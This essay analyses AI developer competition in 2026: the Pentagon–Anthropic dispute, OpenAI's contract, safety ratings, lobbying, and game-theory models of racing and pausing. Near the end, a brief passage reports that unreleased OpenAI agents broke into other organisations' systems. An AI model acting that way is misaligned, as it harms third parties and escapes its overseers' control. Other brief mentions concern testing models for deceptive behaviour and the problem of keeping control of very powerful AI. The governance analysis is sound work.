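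Anthropic can end this pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise. A rival deciding whether to slow down too can see that Anthropic has paused, but can't work out from any rule how long the pause will last.

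## Do developers with different values act differently under the same pressure?

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused, the government cut ties with it, and OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. Values can therefore change what a company does, even when the consequences are severe. The leading developers have grown more alike in other ways, including their willingness to work for armed forces and their retreat from promises to pause.

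### Two hypotheses

The convergence hypothesis holds that companies competing for the same customers, chips and investors end up acting alike because incentives outweigh their founders' beliefs, which remain mainly in mission statements. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the AI laboratories "succumb to the incentives" (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). If he is right, a company's conduct should depend on its position in the race, and two companies should respond to the same offer in the same way.

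The divergence hypothesis is that developers' values still affect how they act under competitive pressure. It predicts that two companies may respond differently to the same offer, and that each will stick to its stated beliefs even when doing so costs it money. Armstrong and colleagues' race model is compatible with this, since in the model a team that doesn't mind losing to its rival takes more care than one that does.

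Different conduct alone doesn't show that developers' values affect how they act, because companies also face different incentives. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which want reliable software, so it would have reason to look careful even if its founders cared only about profit. The most informative cases are those in which two developers face the same demand at the same time and the more careful response loses money.

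Developers can also act differently without changing the outcome. If one company turns down a job on principle and another takes it, the customer still gets what it wanted.

### The Pentagon's demand

Much of the public record of the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

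That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services, so other developers that wanted military work faced the same demand. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each of the company's two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance. The company thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which might kill American soldiers or civilians by mistake. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It said that, as far as it knew, neither restriction had affected any government mission.

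Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. The government didn't dispute her account. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a supplier too dangerous to use would not also be indispensable.

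Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The government said Anthropic was trying to control the armed forces. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that private companies should not be involved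 in operational decisions and that his two exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

Michael's emails weaken his case, because an official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to keep negotiating. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the deal as safer than Anthropic's. OpenAI named the same two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It said it wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and had told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk. The two companies' terms differed in these ways:

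| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful uses |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, limits based on existing law; from March 2, no intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
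| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI had a good point about enforcement. It runs filters on the Pentagon's use of its models and can update them. The court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its usage policy by technical means.

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker, however, because it depends on the Pentagon's policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stand today, but in the wording it has published, only the directive on autonomous weapons is dated to a particular version. OpenAI also argues that autonomous weapons would have to run the model on board, which a cloud-only deal doesn't allow. That argument is less reassuring for a weapon that keeps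 a data link, because it could use the model through the cloud.

In a memo to staff that leaked on March 4, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of its messaging "straight up lies". The next day he apologised for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views. Altman conceded that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and said it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

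The companies started from somewhat different positions. Anthropic risked losing the classified business it already had, while OpenAI stood to win some, and the Pentagon may have offered OpenAI wording that Anthropic never saw. Politics may also have mattered. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a group supporting Trump, and Amodei told his staff that the government disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

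Even so, this is the best evidence that developers with different values act differently under the same pressure. Anthropic knew that refusing would cost it government contracts and might cost far more. It later told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the clause, as xAI had done for classified work a few days earlier.

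### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's order on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

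Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

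The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the company's actions mattered, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which keeps full control of the filters on the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, and this supports Judge Lin's view that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing in public.

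The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Contractors that rely on Claude for federal work still face legal risk and disruption, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

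### What did the refusal achieve?

The Pentagon could still get advanced AI after the refusal, because Hegseth had several suppliers to choose from. A customer needs only one supplier to agree, so the least scrupulous developer can decide the outcome even if most have scruples. For example, if four developers each have a 70 percent chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do, all four will refuse only 24 percent of the time.

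Anthropic also did not stop supplying the military at once. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, and Amodei offered to provide Claude at nominal cost until it was complete. Amodei objected to two uses of AI in war and supported many others.

Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms. OpenAI published its contract wording the next day and answered both of Anthropic's objections. On March 2 it added the ban on surveillance with purchased personal data, a practice its first version had not mentioned. Anthropic had just lost its contracts over a specific standard, so critics of the deal could hold OpenAI to the same one. Nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI would have signed otherwise, but it would have had much less reason to publish and then tighten the terms of an uncontroversial deal.

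Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 13, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Companies have to worry about losing researchers who admire a competitor's stand.

Consumers rewarded Anthropic as well. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal. But the chart doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or paid, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

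Anthropic survived its refusal and went on to multiply its revenue and hold the largest share sale on record. This is only limited reassurance for other companies, because a judge suspended the harshest penalties within a month. A smaller developer might not have lasted that long.

### How outside experts rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

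| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
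| Mistral, a French developer | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

These grades show large differences in conduct, but a founder's fear of AI doesn't predict them well. Musk has warned about extinction for longer than Amodei, yet xAI received a failing grade, and the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Meta, whose leaders were long the most dismissive of such fears, came fourth. A founder's stated worry evidently matters less than what he builds into the company.

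The companies are most alike in existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, and none scored above a D+. A developer can publish more documents without slowing down, but solving the control problem might take years, so competition would probably do the most damage here. The low grades may also reflect how hard the problem is, since even a company with no rivals might not have solved it.

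The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Google and OpenAI had made their precautions depend on what rivals did about a year before Anthropic dropped its promise. The companies seem to have converged at different speeds, with values affecting how long each one held out. All four also used to ban military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's refusal was therefore an exception to a general move towards defence work, and the experts still criticised its "questionable military engagements".

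The institute isn't neutral. It campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and several graders share its fears, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, and Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Tallinn's link might raise suspicions about Anthropic's first place, but Musk's donation clearly didn't help xAI.

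The method also favours companies that disclose a lot. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which didn't answer the survey, hold four of the five lowest scores. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which outsiders can examine and businesses can fit with their own safeguards. The evidence ends on June 3, so the grades leave out OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn and Anthropic's in November.

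### Who gives models away

Most developers publish open weights when it suits their business, though doing so looks like a matter of principle. Meta published the weights of its best models while it trailed OpenAI, then kept its newest model closed once it could charge for it. OpenAI moved the other way. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and that August OpenAI published the weights of two models, though not of its strongest. Google and xAI also publish the weights of weaker or older models and sell access to their best.

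DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Mistral publish far more of their models' weights, and all of them are trying to win users from better-known American companies. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, which fits its fear of misuse but also its business of selling access. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a developer's values from whether it publishes weights, since nearly every company's choice also serves its interests. They could learn much more from a leader that gave away its best model, or a struggling follower that refused to publish for safety reasons.

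### Money and lobbying

Developers differ more clearly in the laws they support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass harm and made it easier for the state to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill and a year later signed SB 53, a milder disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI asked the state to exempt companies that followed comparable federal or European rules.

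The same split appeared in campaign spending before the 2026 elections:

- **Leading the Future** began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Marc Andreessen's investment firm and from Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. A Republican and a Democratic strategist run it. It wants light national rules in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.
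- **Public First Action** backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run it, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.
- **American Technology Excellence Project** is Meta's own group. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into it to support state politicians friendly to the industry.

This is strong evidence that the companies acted differently, because they were spending money on opposite sides of the same question. Anthropic's position also harmed its own interests, since it angered an administration that was one of its customers. The Future of Life Institute found that the public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their conduct or their stance on legislation. It didn't make this criticism of Anthropic, but its evidence predates Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026, which was weaker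 than Amodei's public proposals. The companies probably differ less in private than their donations suggest.

### Is there a race to the top?

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Eleven other companies had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026, some before any law required it. According to Williams and Freund, the frameworks also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, Anthropic's voluntary framework helped lead to laws that its rivals must follow.

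Rivalry wasn't the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish frameworks, and later adopters may have been keeping that promise or preparing for new laws. The Future of Life Institute observed that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

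Copying a document is also easier than copying a demanding precaution. Twelve companies with frameworks could all be less careful than one company that had promised to stop and meant it. Companies can also copy a rival's retreat from a commitment, and the pledges to pause show that rivals sometimes end up in the same weaker position.

Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, which could push standards up. If two developers made this promise and one built a better filter against weapons questions, the other would have to try to match it. Any improvement the second made would then oblige the first to try to match that, so standards could rise step by step without putting either at a disadvantage. When only one company is bound, the process stops once it has caught up, so Williams and Freund urge other developers to make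 the same promise. Even then, the promise would apply only to safeguards that rivals can see and cheaply imitate, which excludes long delays.

Public ratings can push in the same direction. The institute publishes its index partly to put companies' reputations at stake, and Tegmark told Axios that it was already influencing discussions inside the companies. Few showed any interest at first, but five of the nine answered the latest survey. Meta rose from a D to a D+ in about half a year. But OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C, and xAI fell from a D to an F, apparently with little effect on xAI's ability to find customers. Reputation seems to influence companies that already want to look responsible.

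### When rivals don't believe each other

Competitors with different values may also dismiss each other's warnings. A developer will at least read the evidence if it thinks its rival is sincere but mistaken, but may ignore it if it thinks the rival is raising safety concerns to gain an advantage.

A made-up example shows how much distrust of a rival can weaken its warnings. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain training method is dangerous. An honest rival would warn about the method 90 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the developer should raise its estimate to 69 percent. Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival would issue the warning whatever the evidence, to slow others down. The same warning should then raise its estimate only to 30 percent. This could happen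 even if the warning were sincere and both companies were reasoning well.

The Pentagon dispute gave many reasons for such distrust. Amodei accused OpenAI of theatre, while OpenAI wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their safety guardrails for national security work. Hegseth had privately called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but in public he used the company's creed against it, dismissing the concerns as the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". People came to treat a claim about the reliability of autonomous weapons, which engineers could test, as a sign of which side someone was on.

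Hostility doesn't always stop companies from dealing with each other. On February 12 Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil". By November Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from his company through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, far more than in their first agreement in May. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in early 2027. But a rival's claim that a model might one day deceive people is harder to check than a computing deal, where the buyer can count the chips it has rented.

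Rivalry can also improve scrutiny, because competitors have the skill and the motive to find each other's mistakes, as they did with Grok 4's missing safety report. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, some of which were unflattering to the company doing the testing. They did so even though Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a commercial dispute.

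People who distrust a developer are most likely to accept its warnings when they can check them. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a threat to national security, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Officials didn't have to trust Anthropic's motives, because they could easily confirm the software flaws that Mythos found.

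## When would self-interested rivals hold back on their own?

Companies that care only about profit can slow down together, without a law or a contract, if the danger is high enough and each would soon notice the other speeding up. At their joint appearance in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, but Dario Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In September the two economists published a second model, of when companies would hold back without enforcement.

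### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In the September model, Fudenberg and Koh imagine two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). As alignment research and public institutions improve, the level of capability that the world can handle safely rises at a steady speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and which the companies can't change. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below this safety threshold. Once it goes above the threshold, both companies face a risk of disaster, which may grow as it goes further above. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

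A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow if they advance together. At full speed, they grow at a rate of α − β a year. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose they start level, exactly at the safety threshold. They can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing at speed g, which never takes them above the threshold. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, each company is worth the following multiple of its current annual profit:

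Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

The hazard acts like an extra discount rate, because profits stop after a disaster. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.6 and α − β is 0.10 a year, they give up growth of 4 percent a year, so pacing is at least as good for both when the hazard is 4 percent a year or more.

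### Why they may race anyway

Above 4 percent, both companies would be better off pacing, but each may still race because it expects the other to. When both slow down, each loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own capability and gets back (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too. A company that slows down alone gets nothing back. It also gains little safety, because the hazard depends on the more advanced company, so slowing down helps only while it is ahead. If its rival always races, racing is still its best response as long as the hazard is no more than (1 − g)α.

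If α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, that upper limit is 10 percent a year, which gives three regions:

- Below 4 percent, the companies can't sustain joint pacing, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did.
- From 4 to 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

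The table works this out for a discount rate of 12 percent. All these rates are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium | Longest pause worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 16.7 | 25.0 | Racing | None |
| 5% a year | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing | 1.5 years |
| 7% a year | 16.7 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing | 3.5 years |
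| 12% a year | 16.7 | 7.1 | Pacing | 6.0 years |

The last column applies to companies that are already above the threshold. They would have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the AI they have already built stays dangerous while they wait. At a hazard of 5 percent, two level companies would pause if safety could catch up within a year and a half. Otherwise they would keep racing, even if self-interest would have stopped them earlier in the race.

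In the middle region, even a small loss from slowing down alone can prevent a truce. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two level companies would each be worth 16 percent more if both slowed down than if both raced. A company with a small lead would lose 1.5 percent if it slowed down while its rival kept racing. The companies can protect a truce by each threatening to race forever once either of them races. The threat is believable in this region because racing is the best response to a racing rival.

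Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the limits fall from 4 and 10 percent to 2 and 5 percent. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, patience also helps, because patient companies give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

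Fiercer rivalry can make a truce more attractive. If β rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the companies mostly take profit from each other and gain little by advancing together, so the lower limit falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. The upper limit stays at 10 percent, so the outcome depends on what each company expects over a wider range.

Companies have less reason to hold back when their profits are growing quickly. If advancing together raised both companies' profits by 40 percent a year instead of 10, the hazard would have to reach 16 percent a year before pacing became more profitable than racing. A 10 percent chance of disaster over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year. Two companies that believed this figure and cared only about profit would race at either growth rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies count only their own lost profits. A company that also cared about harm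 to everyone else would be willing to pace at a lower hazard, so its values could determine whether it paces.

A truce also requires the leader to give up its lead in exchange for a safer future. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader slows down to let it catch up, either at once or after racing a little longer. Holden Karnofsky expects trailing companies to treat a leader's pause as a chance to overtake. In this model, they would use it to catch up and then slow down too. If safety is far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead and race.

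The model is too optimistic about the industry in two ways. It includes only two companies, but at least four are now close to the front, and any one of them could break a truce. It also assumes that both companies know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so a company that sincerely thinks safety is well advanced will seem to be cheating to a company that disagrees.

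### Three labs that cannot punish each other

In Gan's model, three racing labs reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The labs can't enforce a truce themselves, because each one devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making AI more capable and so can't respond if a rival speeds up.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, just enough to offset getting the rewards a month later. A lab deciding for itself counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times that reduction. Competition for the commercial prize raises the requirement by another 0.075, because every month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent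 chance of the prize, up from 33 percent when all three are level.

Taking away one cause at a time gives these results:

| What makes the labs hurry | Computing power spent on capability | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the uncounted harm to rivals | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize alone | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The uncounted harm alone | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

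Neither cause alone produces anything like today's race, but their effects multiply when combined, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs three times as much safety to justify giving up any advantage, including its chance at the prize. The ignored danger includes only harm to the other two labs, so a rule that served everyone might require an even slower pace.

A rule that nearly stops capability research for more than five years is hard to imagine in practice. If the rule could delay the final result by no more than 12 months, the best version would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, which is still a large improvement on 75 percent.

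Both models also assume that people learn how to make AI safer while they wait. In Gan's model, if safety research produced nothing, a slower pace would only keep the world exposed for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. A pause without safety work would therefore be counterproductive.

### One lab's restraint, open findings and audits

If one of Gan's labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. This is 27 percent of the reduction that the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

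An 18-point fall is a lot for one lab to achieve. But a lab that cared only about profit would never choose to do this, because by Gan's formulas it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would drop from one in three to roughly 1 percent.

When one company slows down, its rivals might not slow down at all. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that one company's visible restraint leads the others to hold back too. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan's standard settings put the prize at exactly three times that amount, so if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals keep the same pace, but if it slows down a lot, they slow down somewhat.

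Publishing research works much better in the model, at least in an ideal form. If every lab immediately published every discovery about capability, none could get ahead, and their decisions would no longer leave out the harm to rivals. Each lab's research would contribute a third of the shared progress and a third of the shared danger, so a lab weighing the two would choose the common rule's pace even without a speed limit.

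Gan doesn't explain why a lab would publish. A lab that published alone would give its work to competitors and get nothing in return. Delaying publication by a few months, or keeping some research private, would give the lab a head start and restore some of the competition. Foreign developers and criminals could also read the findings.

Audits without a speed limit reduce the risk less than one might hope. This is roughly what the White House Accord of September 2026 provides. If auditors made every lab raise its safety research from 5 percent of computing power to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 54 percent. The labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, because safer technology makes moving fast less dangerous. With a common speed limit, the same amount of safety research would bring the chance of catastrophe down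 to 4 percent.

Still, 21 points is slightly more than one lab achieves by almost stopping, and no lab has to give up the prize. The result also overstates how far labs would offset the audits, because Gan's model ignores their income from services. At those shares, labs would have no computing power left for customers, which would certainly matter to Anthropic and OpenAI, with their billions in sales each quarter. But an audit that only confirmed existing practices would add no safety research, so in this model it would change nothing.

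### If the danger is 25 percent

Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model's other numbers so that racing at full speed produces it. The model's results therefore can't be evidence for that figure. The figures for one lab's restraint and for audits come from this fitted version.

Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe under racing. The common rule lowers that chance to about 4 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab accepts a month's delay if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 0.017, about a fifth of the earlier figure. The harm to rivals that each lab leaves out of its calculation matters more here. With no prize, the labs would spend 5.2 percent of their computing power on capability, compared with 0.33 percent in the earlier run. The prize's average share of the extra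 danger therefore falls from 65 percent to 44 percent.

A common rule is therefore worth having at either level of danger, but the case for concentrating on the prize depends on the higher one. If the danger of a headlong race is below about 12 percent, the method fails, because no strength of contest makes the labs choose the pace that Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those respondents weren't asked about a headlong race, and their figures for one might be higher, but anyone who thinks the danger of such a race is that low can't use Gan's percentages.

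### Does it help if rivals know more about each other?

Formal models seem to disagree about whether rivals are more careful when capabilities are unknown. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that a race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy by letting each company hide a new model from its rival for a fixed time before releasing it. A company that breaks a truce can race for that whole time before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built. With the invented rates used above and a hazard of 5 percent a year, a truce survives if companies can hide their progress for up to 2.8 years. At 4.2 percent, where pacing is only just better than racing, it survives only if they can hide it for less than seven months. Above 10 percent, it survives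 however long they can hide it.

The two results differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see. In the 2013 model, each team sets its precautions once, so a team that knows its rival's skill learns only how many precautions, if any, it must drop to win. In the 2026 model, companies choose repeatedly, so they can see a rival break the truce and respond, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. If companies can't respond in time, this truce fails too. In the region where both outcomes are possible, a long enough period of secrecy always destroys it. Openness also can't create a truce where the hazard is too low for companies to benefit from pacing.

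The teams in the 2013 model also have no truce to protect, because the model has only one equilibrium for each state of knowledge. Armstrong and his colleagues recognised this limit, noting that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and so to reach an agreement if they need one.

Even when nobody can respond, openness isn't always harmful. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models states racing for a powerful military technology, with luck also affecting who wins. When states learn one another's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less and those that are close together cut more precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only if a small lead nearly decides the race. In one of the paper's examples, openness becomes more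 dangerous than secrecy once an evenly matched state could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by dropping a tenth of its precautions.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of a large arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits their theory, but they chose it as an illustration, and it doesn't test their model against other explanations.

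Knowing exactly where everyone stands does the most harm when competitors are closely matched, as AI developers are. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raises the concern that if developers share the results of dangerous-capability tests, one that learns it is behind might sacrifice safety to catch up. As one remedy, it considers having developers rely more on telling each other about alignment problems. A warning that a certain training method makes models deceptive helps a rival be careful without revealing how far behind it is.

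Trust also affects whether rivals stop. In their July model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that stopping is permanent, that news of it reaches the rival after a delay, and that each company suspects the other might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. Companies that trust each other very little race until disaster, while those that trust each other a great deal will probably stop. At levels of trust in between, faster news can make things worse, because each company is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

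Their numerical example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, with a hazard of 1 a year for as long as either company keeps going. It also assumes that each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race on. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. A small increase in openness can therefore end a truce, even though a larger increase would make one possible again.

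Countries face a similar timing problem. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between two equally capable countries holds only if a secret programme would need a lead of about seven months or more to be decisive. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses let an agreement last longer.

A truce between companies therefore depends on rivals learning quickly how fast each is moving now, though they don't need to see one another's methods. METR's report on Anthropic came close to providing this information. It estimated how fast the company was improving its models and left out details that competitors might copy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators in this way, to reveal progress before release. But METR visited one company once, and a truce would require evaluators to work inside every leading developer and report often enough for the others to react.

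Such checks are probably more necessary than the September model implies, because the model assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer releases it. Companies already use internal models to speed up their own research, and in 2026 OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into other organisations' systems. A developer that races in secret can therefore gain an advantage, and cause a disaster, before it releases anything its rivals can see.

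## Can the companies agree to slow down?

So far, the companies have agreed that they may have to slow down, but on little else. Between July and December 2026, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. As of December 5, none of their companies had accepted a shared limit on development speed.

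| Date in 2026 | Initiative | What the companies promise | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
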